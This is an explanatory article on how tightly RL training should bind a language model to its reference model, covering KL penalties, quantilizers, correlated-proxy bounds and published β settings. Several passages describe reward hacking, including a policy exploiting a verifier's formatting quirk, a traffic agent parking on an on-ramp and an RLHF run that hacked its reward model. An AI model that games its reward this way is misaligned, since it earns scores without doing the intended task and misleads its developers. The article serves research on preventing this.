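# How far a language model may drift from its reference model, given how reliable its feedback is

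## The reference model, the drift limit and the kinds of feedback

Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to write fluent text by predicting the next word across a very large corpus and, usually, by imitating example answers. The model writes responses to prompts, some source of feedback scores each response, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Enough of this training moves the model far from where it began, and developers often limit how far it can move. They disagree about how tight the limit should be, and in particular about whether it should be tighter when the scores come from a fallible learned scorer than when they come from an automatic check on a mathematical answer or a computer program.

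### How a policy learns from a reward

Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In each round, the policy writes a batch of responses, and each response receives a number called the *proxy reward*. This number stands in for the *true reward*, which is what the designers want but nobody can measure on millions of responses. The algorithm then raises the probability of tokens (words or pieces of words) in responses that scored better than expected, lowers the probability of tokens in those that scored worse, and repeats the process with a new batch from the updated policy.

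Two algorithms dominate the literature, and they differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, a second network predicts it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no such network and instead compares each response with the average of several responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that training the reasoning model R1-Zero used 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step, over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses in total.

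Alongside the policy, developers keep a *reference model*, usually a copy of the policy from the start of training, which is not updated. It is used only to supply the probability it assigns to each response the policy writes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the method to language models, gives several reasons for penalizing the policy's distance from the reference model. The penalty keeps the output varied. It also keeps the policy in the region where the learned reward is valid, because the reward model was trained on text from the reference model. Finally, the penalty had to keep continuations coherent and on topic, because human labelers judged only whether they were cheerful or vividly descriptive. Only the second reason depends on the feedback being fallible.

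### Measuring drift in nats

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of response y and ρ(y) for the reference model's. Then

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / ρ(y)],

with the sum running over all responses. In words, it is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over the responses that the policy itself writes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

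Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, and after some training the policy gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. Response A contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) = −0.22, B contributes nothing, and C contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.80. The divergence is 0.58 nats. Because the policy's own probabilities do the weighting, the large cost comes from taking up a response that the reference model would seldom write. Giving up one of its favourites costs little in itself. (With the two models swapped, the same numbers give 0.50 nats, so KL is not a distance in the strict sense.)

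Nobody can list all the responses a real model could give, so the KL divergence has to be estimated. The standard method, described in Lambert's *Lecture 10* from a course on this stage of training, is to sample responses from the policy, add up the log-probabilities of their tokens under each model, and subtract. The total grows with the length of the response. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 0.24 nats over the 24-token continuations that Ziegler and colleagues trained on, and to 100 nats over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. A KL figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is per token or per response.

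### The penalized objective and its optimum

The most common limit is a price. Training maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(π, ρ),

where the *KL coefficient* β is the amount of reward that one nat of drift must earn to be worth its cost. This objective has an exact solution, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive:

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

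Here r(y) is the reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. So the best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. In the three-response example, let the rewards be 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C.

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.25 | 0 |
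| 1 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 3% | 19% | 78% | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | under 1% | 2% | 98% | 0.99 | 2.18 |

The odds of C against A rise by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the policy moves all its probability to C, and the divergence approaches ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, the most this reward can produce. A response that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero for any β.

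The rewards enter the formula only through r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have a mean of zero and a variance of one on the reference model's text, and used β = 0.1 and β = 0.03 for two summarization tasks. DeepSeek-AI used β = 0.001 with mostly pass-or-fail rewards. DeepSeek-AI's limit is probably much looser, but the coefficients alone are not enough to show this.

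Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. A large β then discounts the evidence, which is natural if one distrusts it. They concede, however, that the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on choosing settings such as β. A training run also may not reach the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum for one artificial reward, and their policy was still well short of it after two million continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

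### Other ways to limit movement

A *divergence budget* replaces the KL penalty with a cap, so that training maximizes expected reward while keeping KL at or below some number K. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, notes that the solution has the same exponential form, with β taking whatever value uses up the budget. The two methods are therefore equivalent in theory, but they can behave differently in training. Under a fixed penalty, a reward model that gives some odd kind of text an enormous score can cause an enormous move away from the reference model, which a cap would prevent. Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β, differing only in their random seed, could end at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to reach a target KL, 6 nats for descriptive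 continuations and 10 for cheerful ones.

Early stopping needs no extra term. Developers watch a measure they trust more than the reward and end the run when that measure starts to fall. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes the pattern to watch for, in which task reward rises steadily and KL climbs without bound while scores on a held-out evaluation fall, typically somewhere between steps 100 and 300. Developers can also drop one source of reward early or add it late. DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training R1, because it had found that longer use could lead to *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns the proxy reward without doing the intended task.

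Clipping, which PPO and GRPO both use, limits how fast a policy drifts from the reference model but not how far it can eventually drift. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio between its probability under the policy being updated and its probability under the policy that generated the current batch. Once the ratio leaves a set interval, typically 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm removes the incentive to push it further out. The updated policy then generates the next batch, and the next ratios are measured against that policy. A token's probability can therefore rise from 1% to 95% over 25 batches, growing by a factor of 1.2 each time, without the ratio ever leaving the interval.

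Clipping is also only a rough limit on how fast the model changes. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that a rare token going from 0.01% to 1% has a ratio of 100 and triggers the clip, although hardly any probability has moved, whereas a common token falling from 99% to 80% has a ratio of 0.81 and passes. When the learning steps are small enough, the ratios stay inside the clipping interval, and according to the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), clipping then has no effect on the main course of training.

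*Simple Flow Gradient* (2026) used robot-control policies to show that limiting the size of each update differs from limiting how far a policy ends up from its start. A bound on each update cut the total length of the policy's path from about 1,400 to 80, yet the policy still ended 2.3 units from its start, against 3.3 without the bound. An anchor to the starting policy, the counterpart of a reference penalty, held the final distance to about 1.1, even though the path was longer, at about 430. These policies controlled robots, but the same geometry applies to language models.

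Updating the reference model during training can make the reference penalty limit how fast the policy drifts rather than how far. DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps to leave room for exploration over a long run. *What Broke & Why* warns that these updates make the penalty less effective at preserving the original model's abilities, and recommends keeping the reference fixed and either raising β or stopping training earlier.

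### Best-of-n as a yardstick

There is a way to pursue reward without training anything. In *best-of-n* sampling, the reference model writes n responses and the user keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This too defines a new distribution over responses, and for years papers gave its divergence from the reference model as

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 10 that is 1.40 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 5.91. Drift grows so slowly with n that matching the 10 nats of Ziegler's cheerful continuations would take about 60,000 draws per prompt. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* likewise puts the KL of reinforcement learning far above that of best-of-n.

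Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. The bound is close when each response is so improbable that the n draws rarely include the same one twice. With coarse rewards, it can be far too high. In their example, two responses are equally likely, and one scores 1 and the other 0. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This matters when comparing best-of-n under a pass/fail check with best-of-n under a reward model.

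Mroueh bounds how much drift can raise the average proxy reward. If rewards under the reference model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average can rise by at most σ·√(2·KL). With σ = 1, the rise is at most 2 points at two nats of drift and 4 points at eight. The bound holds for any algorithm, and each additional nat raises it by less than the one before.

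### Where the feedback comes from

A *reward model* is a language model with its output layer changed to produce a single score. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four responses at a time and trained the model to score the chosen one above the rest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a language model on a reward model's scores. The labels are noisy. On two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired labelers only 38% and 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

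A *judge model* is a general-purpose language model that receives written instructions for grading. DeepSeek-AI used DeepSeek-V3 as a judge to produce preference data. The model wrote its own answer before comparing the two in a pair, and it judged each pair four times with the order shuffled. The developers kept only pairs with a clear margin and trained a reward model on 66,000 such pairs. A judge can also score responses directly during training, without a reward model.

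The remaining sources are *verifiers*, automatic checks that pass or fail a response. Training on them is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An answer matcher compares the final answer with a stored one and gives 1 or 0. It ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess also scores 1. DeepSeek-AI's science set had many multiple-choice questions with four options, on which blind guessing passes a quarter of the time.

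A test suite checks a program by running it on prepared inputs, so the quality of the check depends on those inputs. When the original tests for some competition problems were not public, DeepSeek-AI had a language model write candidate tests, threw out any that correct solutions failed, and kept those that exposed known wrong solutions. A program can still pass every test and be wrong on an input the tests don't include.

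A proof checker, such as the one in the language Lean, accepts a proof only if each step follows by formal rules. DeepSeek-AI left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine. A proof checker removes that difficulty for proofs written in its language, but it cannot establish that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

### Four things "reliable" can mean

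Reliability covers four properties, and a source can do well on one and badly on another. Ranking these sources from unreliable to reliable is therefore not enough to set β.

The most familiar measure of feedback reliability is average correlation, the extent to which a higher proxy reward goes with a higher true reward across a sample of responses. Lambert holds that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with performance in use. The correlation also depends on which responses are sampled, so a reward model that ranks the reference model's text well may poorly rank text from a policy that has drifted far from it.

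People usually quote error rates for verifiers. *Accepted errors* are wrong responses that pass, and *false rejections* are correct responses that fail. A low rate of accepted errors can be misleading when correct responses are scarce. If a policy is right 10% of the time, and the verifier passes every correct response and 5% of the wrong ones, then 31% of the rewarded responses are wrong.

The size of the worst errors also matters. Suppose one response has a reference probability of one in a million and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 points above all the others. No ordinary sample would contain it, so it would not affect any measured correlation. Yet the formula for the optimum gives it a probability of 2% at β = 0.2 and 99.8% at β = 0.1. Mroueh observes that most reward models have no upper bound on their scores. A pass/fail check has one, but a wrong response that passes still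 gets the full reward.

Finally, it matters whether training can find and exploit the errors in the feedback. An algorithm can reinforce a response only if the policy has produced it at least once. R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million responses, so a one-in-a-million response would come up about five times even if the policy never changed. The pattern of the errors matters as well as their frequency. A check that passes a random 1% of wrong responses doesn't favour any kind of wrong response over another. A check that passes every wrong response with a certain formatting quirk may also pass 1% of them at first, but training can then reinforce the quirk until every response has it.

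There are four main views on how to limit drift. Some researchers would set the limit by how reliable the feedback is, allowing little drift with a weak reward model and much more with a sound check. Others would drop the KL penalty wherever a verifier can check the answer, because they think the penalty then mostly holds back learning. A third group considers KL the wrong safeguard because it measures how far a policy has moved rather than whether the move was harmful, and would rely on other protections. A fourth would keep some limit even with perfect feedback, to preserve variety and abilities that the reward does not measure.

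## The case for tying the drift limit to the reliability of the feedback

A reward is information about which responses are good, and on this view a policy should drift only as far as the quality of that information justifies. Several theorists have turned this idea into formulas that calculate a drift limit from a measure of reliability. In all of them, the limit rises with reliability, but they use different measures of reliability and different assumptions about the errors that a single number leaves out.

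### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimal policy under the KL penalty as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that the penalized objective equals a constant minus β times the policy's KL divergence from this posterior, so the best possible policy is the posterior. Korbak and colleagues also separate choosing a target distribution from training a policy to match it. The coefficient β is part of the target, so it should reflect how good the evidence is, whatever the training algorithm.

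Bayes' rule multiplies prior odds by the strength of the evidence. Similarly, the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of one response over another by exp(1/β) for each point by which the first response's reward is higher. The penalty coefficient β therefore sets how strongly each point counts as evidence. When the penalty is weak, the policy treats the observed reward as what *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls "absolute truth".

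The accuracy of the feedback determines a matching β. Suppose a judge compares two responses, picks the better one 60% of the time, and gives its pick one more point than the other. The odds that its pick is better are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and the matching β is the one that makes exp(1/β) equal 1.5, which is about 2.5. If the judge is right 99% of the time, the odds are 99 to 1 and β drops to 0.22. At 99.99%, β is 0.11.

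The Bayesian reading has a problem when some scores are less certain than others, because it favors responses with uncertain scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) replaces each single score with a probability distribution over scores and averages over it as Bayes' rule requires. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the effective reward is μ plus a bonus of s²/(2β). With β = 0.1 and s = 0.3, the bonus is 0.45 points, enough to multiply the response's odds by 90. The bonus arises because the exponential gives far more weight to the chance that a response is better than its mean score than to the chance that it is worse.

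To deduct for uncertainty instead, Hahami and colleagues had to assume an adversary who picks an unfavourable reward distribution and incurs a KL penalty for departing from the believed one. The effective reward is then μ − s²/(2β). Uncertain scores count for less because the designer chose to be cautious, which Bayes' rule alone does not require.

An ordinary KL penalty already contains some of this caution. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, showed that maximizing a penalized reward is equivalent to maximizing reward against an adversary who may alter the scores within a limited set, and that a stronger penalty enlarges the set. It follows that if the proxy overstates each response y by Δ(y), then

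true reward ≥ proxy reward − β · KL(π, ρ) − β · ln E[exp(Δ/β)],

where E is an average over the reference model's responses. Consider again the one-in-a-million response that a reward model scores 2 points too high. At β = 0.2, the last term takes 0.004 points off the guarantee. At β = 0.1, it takes off 0.62. How much penalty is enough therefore depends on the size of the rare errors as well as on the usual accuracy of the scores.

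### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer puts the limit on each response separately. According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, a q-quantilizer ranks the actions of some base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. For a language model, a 0.1-quantilizer would pick at random from the 10% of the reference model's responses with the highest proxy reward. No response can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, so whatever harm the proxy overlooks, the average harm is at most ten times the reference model's. In general, the factor is 1/q. Taylor showed that no other rule with the same guarantee does better on expected utility.

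The designers' trust in the proxy can then determine q. Suppose proxy rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the designers believe that the proxy misses harm worth k points in the average response. After subtracting this hidden harm, a q-quantilizer's average reward is guaranteed to be at least the average proxy reward of the top fraction q, minus k/q. The q that maximizes this guarantee is about 18% if k is 0.1, 2.6% if k is 0.01, and 0.33% if k is 0.001. A quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference model is ln(1/q), so these values of q correspond to divergence budgets of 1.7, 3.6 and 5.7 nats. Each tenfold reduction in k raises the budget by about two nats.

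The guarantee is weak if the reference model often makes mistakes that the reward model misses, because k is then large and no choice of q helps much. *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, states the underlying assumption that a teacher may leave some failures out of the reward function, but not those the teacher often commits. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A policy that separately quantilizes two successive steps at 10% can make a harmful pair of actions 100 times as likely, and this factor can grow tenfold with each further step.

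### A bound from correlation

Designers rarely know the average harm that a proxy fails to measure, but they can estimate the proxy's correlation with a more trusted score. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this correlation to limit drift. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, which for a language model is the reference model. (Here r is a correlation coefficient, not the reward r(y) in the earlier formula.) A sufficiently accurate learned reward meets this definition. For example, if its mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is 10% of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9.

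Theorem 5.1 in their paper measures drift by the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the average of π(y)/ρ(y) over the policy's own responses, minus 1. For the earlier three-response example, where the KL divergence was 0.58 nats, χ² is 1.87. Let P be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference model, in standard deviations of the proxy, and let T be its gain in true reward, in standard deviations of the true reward. Then

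T ≥ (1/r) · [P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the reference model's responses, and writing the proxy as r times the true reward plus an error. On those responses, the error has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². As the policy moves, it may favour responses that the proxy overrates, which raises the average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this rise is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond this amount must come from the true reward.

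Maximizing the right-hand side gives a training objective, proxy reward minus λ√χ², with a penalty weight of

λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference model.

| Correlation r | Penalty weight λ | Break-even χ² for a proxy gain of one σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87σ | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.44σ | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.14σ | 50 |
| 0.999 | 0.04σ | 500 |

If r = 0.9 and a policy has raised the proxy by one standard deviation, errors can account for at most 0.87 of that gain at χ² = 4. The guaranteed true gain is then (1 − 0.87)/0.9, or 0.14 standard deviations. At χ² = 5.3, errors could account for the whole gain, so no true gain is guaranteed. At χ² = 9, the true reward could have fallen by 0.34 standard deviations. The weight λ declines slowly as feedback improves, falling only about threefold when r moves ten times closer to 1.

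The same formula applies to a pass/fail check, because the check's correlation with correctness follows from its error rates. For the earlier check, which passes 5% of wrong responses, and a reference model that is right 10% of the time, r is 0.81 and λ is 0.59σ, a heavier weight than for a reward model with r = 0.9. If the check passed only 0.1% of wrong responses, r would rise to 0.995 and λ would fall to 0.10σ. The correlation also depends on the prompts, and r is 0.95 for the original check when the reference model is right half the time. On this view, a checkable task justifies a loose limit only if the check is accurate enough on the prompts used.

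The bound protects only against reward hacking, which Laidlaw and colleagues say has occurred when the optimized policy has a lower true reward than the base policy. A positive right-hand side rules this out but does not show where true reward peaks. They also proved that for any r below 1 there are cases in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived the exact worst case, in which the weight becomes √(1 − r²)/r and grows without limit as r approaches zero.

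### Why the theorem does not use KL

A correlation limits the variance of the proxy's errors but barely limits the largest of them. With r = 0.9, the error variance is 0.19, and a single response with a reference probability of one in a million could be wrong by 436 standard deviations without exceeding it. A useful measure of drift must therefore rise sharply when the policy makes a very rare response much more likely, and KL does not. A KL budget of 2.3 nats, the divergence of a 0.1-quantilizer, allows a policy to raise that one response to a probability of about 20%, whereas the quantilizer could raise it only to one in 100,000. The χ² divergence is about 41,000 for the 20% policy and 9 for the quantilizer.

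Laidlaw and colleagues explain the difference through the log-ratio of the two probabilities. As a response's log-ratio grows, its contribution to KL grows linearly and its contribution to χ² exponentially. A KL version of the theorem is possible but needs the further assumption that large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution. For those who think KL is the wrong safeguard, a central issue is whether real reward models meet that assumption.

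The theorem compares policies by their *occupancy measures*, the distributions of situations and actions they produce over time, whereas the usual penalty compares only the actions chosen in each situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step chooses similar actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a penalty on action distributions alone cannot, in general, guarantee an improvement. The two comparisons are the same for a language model that answers one prompt with one response. They can differ when a model uses tools or holds a long conversation, because it doesn't control the replies it receives.

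### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and RLHF. In each environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy without a penalty produced a policy that earned less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. The trained car stopped permanently on the on-ramp, which kept highway traffic moving fast but stranded the cars behind it.

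For RLHF, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the proxy was a reward model with 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with the best coefficient for each kind of penalty. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
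| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The glucose results show the largest practical difference. The usual penalty prevented disastrous results but did no better than the base policy, while the occupancy penalty closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward, which scored −43.4. Nearly all of that gain came from comparing occupancies. A KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9, close to the χ² occupancy result, while a χ² penalty on actions scored only −74.8. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on the occupancy of states alone scored best, at −10.24.

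Occupancy and action penalties coincide in RLHF, so the RLHF experiment compared only the choice of divergence. The median result was better with chi-squared than with KL by only 0.13, while the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds. Chi-squared's clearer advantage was consistency. When a judge model compared the trained policies with the base policy, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons, while the KL runs won between 12% and 54% because one of them had hacked the reward.

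These experiments did not test the formula that links the weight to r. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a wide range of coefficients and reported the best result, and they used one proxy per environment, so they never compared a more reliable proxy with a less reliable one. In the four environments without a language model, the best chi-squared weight was about 0.2σ, which the formula gives for a correlation of 0.98. In RLHF it was about 0.001σ, which would require a correlation of 0.9999995, and no reward model of 70 million parameters is likely to be that good. A more plausible r of 0.9 would give a weight of about 0.35 in that experiment. At the nearest weights they tried, 0.25 and 0.8, true reward was 16.22 and 16.13, slightly below the base policy. The comparison is not exact, since the RLHF runs penalized χ² itself rather than its square root. Still, nothing in the results suggests that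 a developer could find a good weight by measuring r, though they do show that some penalty beats none when the proxy is hackable.

### What happens when the errors are mild

The theorem allows for the worst errors that a given correlation permits. Now suppose that under the reference model the proxy and true rewards are jointly normal with correlation r, meaning that both follow bell curves and the true reward rises on average along a straight line as the proxy rises. The penalized optimum then shifts the proxy's average upward by √(2K) standard deviations at K nats of drift, which is the most that Mroueh's bound allows. The true reward follows the straight line, so that

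true gain = r · σ · √(2K),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the true reward. Korbak and colleagues listed as unexplained an observation by Bai and colleagues that reward in RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL. The normal case produces this curve for the proxy.

At r = 0.5, two nats of drift give a true gain of one standard deviation, and eight nats give two. At r = 0.9, the gains are 1.8 and 3.6. The less reliable proxy gives a smaller gain for the same drift, but the gain keeps rising with drift in both cases. In the normal case, χ² equals exp(2K) − 1, so we can compare these gains with what the theorem guarantees for the same policy.

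| Correlation r | Drift at which the guarantee runs out (nats) | Actual true gain at that drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.37σ |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | 1.49σ |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 2.35σ |
| 0.999 | 4.17 | 2.88σ |

In every row, a designer who stopped at the guaranteed drift would give up real improvement, but such caution is sometimes right. Suppose instead that the proxy and true rewards are equal and follow a standard normal distribution on 99.9% of the reference model's responses, while the other 0.1% have a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of −5. The correlation is still 0.95. At 6.7 nats of drift, 97% of the optimal policy's responses are of this second kind, and true reward is 4.7 standard deviations below where it started. The theorem allows for a fall of up to 4.9. With jointly normal rewards and the same correlation, true reward would have risen by 3.5 at the same drift. Average correlation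 alone therefore cannot determine the limit, because true reward can either improve steadily or collapse at the same correlation.

Reliability still matters in the mild case if drift does other harm, such as reducing variety or abilities. If each nat of drift loses c points this way, the best limit is (rσ/c)²/2, so raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the limit about 3.2 times as large. This is a sound argument for matching the limit to reliability, but the limit exists because of the other harm, and reliability only adjusts it.

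The stronger argument is that r changes during training. It is defined on the reference model's responses, and Laidlaw and colleagues saw the correlation break down in all five of their environments as training moved the policy into behaviour that the base policy rarely showed. Speed correlated with short commutes on ordinary roads, but that correlation did not predict the effect of parking on an on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a related pattern in language models. Its reward was the log-ratio between a teacher model and the teacher's own reference, which is informative only on some of the text that a student might write. The best KL coefficient differed between teacher–student pairs, and a higher reward did not mean better validation results. The KL coefficient controlled which text the student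 wrote, and therefore whether the reward was still reliable on that text.

To set a limit this way, a designer needs to know how fast reliability declines with drift, which a single measurement at the start cannot show. Some theorists derive a drift budget from the amount of preference data behind the reward model. The source of the feedback also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as the usual remedy for proxies built from samples of the initial policy, and notes that it also limits how much the policy can learn. A reward model is such a proxy, but an answer matcher or a proof checker applies the same rule to every response, however different it is from the reference model's. Such a check may therefore justify a looser limit than its correlation alone would, unless training finds responses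 that it wrongly accepts.

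## The case for dropping the penalty when answers can be checked

An answer matcher applies the same rule to every response, however unusual, and some developers conclude that training on such a check needs no drift penalty. *DAPO* (2025) is a prominent statement of this view. In it, researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on competition mathematics after removing the KL term from the training objective, which is the same as setting β to zero.

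### The argument from long reasoning

RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without taking it far from where it started, so a penalty on drift suits it. *DAPO* argues that "this restriction is not necessary" when training a model to reason at length, because the model's distribution can move far from the initial one. The paper also argues that reward models usually lead to reward hacking, so it uses a rule that scores a response 1 if its final answer is equivalent to the stored one and −1 otherwise.

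The argument needs both points. If a policy has to move far, a penalty makes training harder, but that alone doesn't remove the dangers the penalty guards against. The claim about the reward removes one of them. The researchers also made their check more dependable before dropping the penalty. Programs often fail to parse complicated expressions, so the researchers had a language model rewrite problems to have whole-number answers. A problem whose answer had the form (a + √b)/c, for instance, now asks for a + b + c. Dropping the penalty was the extreme case of setting the limit on drift by how reliable the feedback is.

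A policy may not have to move as far from its reference model as the argument assumes. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that wrote only those correct solutions, in the same proportions as the reference model, would pass every time at a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. With a reward of 1 for passing and β = 0.001, the penalty for that drift is 0.007, while passing every time raises the average reward by 0.999, so a light penalty would hardly discourage it.

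In practice, training changes the length, layout and wording of responses as well as their correctness. For a drift of 100 nats over a long chain of reasoning, the penalty would be 0.1 at β = 0.001 and 10 at β = 0.1. The reward gained from correct answers can outweigh the first penalty but not the second. Whether a penalty interferes with learning therefore depends on β and on how much incidental drift training produces.

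### What the penalty costs

Some developers train without a penalty to allow freer exploration and save memory, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025). The penalty uses extra memory because the reference model has to be kept loaded. At two bytes per parameter, a second copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes, most of the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU.

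The reference model must also score every response, but this takes little time. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a reward that needs one extra scoring pass of the same kind. Over the first 200 steps, the update phase took 15.20 GPU-hours with the extra pass and 15.13 without it, while generating the responses took more than 30.

A heavy penalty also lowers scores. Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a set of competition problems called MATH. They varied β between 0.05 and 1, and accuracy fell as β rose. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, and the run without a penalty beat every run at β = 0.1.

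A penalty is meant to give up some reward in exchange for less drift. Tang and Munos (2025) found in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that a stronger penalty let a policy reach the same reward with less drift, which is useful if staying close to the reference model has some benefit of its own. In the MATH runs, staying close had no benefit that the tests could detect. Shah and colleagues also tested the models on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of the training, and a larger β lowered those scores too.

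### Published settings

Developers have not settled on one practice. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, cite four works that argue for removing the penalty (*DAPO* and the reports on DeepCoder, VAPO and Skywork Open Reasoner), but their own team at NVIDIA kept a small one. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, did the opposite of loosening the limit for checkable tasks. They used a penalty on mathematics with checkable answers, but none in their main runs on proofs and open-ended instructions, which no verifier could check.

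| Work | Model trained | Tasks | Feedback | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics, code, science | Mostly pass/fail checks | 0.001 |
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | Mathematics | Answer matcher | 0 |
| *Scaling Up RL* | A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model | Mathematics, code, science, puzzles, instructions | Automatic checks, some with partial credit | 0.0001 |
| Han and colleagues | Four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters | Mathematics | Answer matcher, alone or with other rewards | 0.001 |
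| Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Two models of 3 billion parameters | Mathematics | Answer matcher or probability of the stored answer | 0.001 |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues | The same two models | Proofs, open-ended instructions | Probability of the stored answer | 0 |

Apart from the zeros, these coefficients are hard to compare. In their runs with an answer matcher, Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave a correct answer a reward of 100, so their coefficient of 0.001 constrains the model as little as 0.00001 would with a reward of 1. GRPO also divides the rewards for each problem by their standard deviation. When 1 of 16 responses passes, the standard deviation is about half what it is when 8 pass, so the same β has about half as much weight relative to the reward on the harder problem.

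### Runs with and without the penalty

*DAPO* reports no comparison of the same method with and without a KL penalty, so its results do not show what removing the penalty achieved. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 30% with ordinary GRPO to 50% as the researchers added five other techniques.

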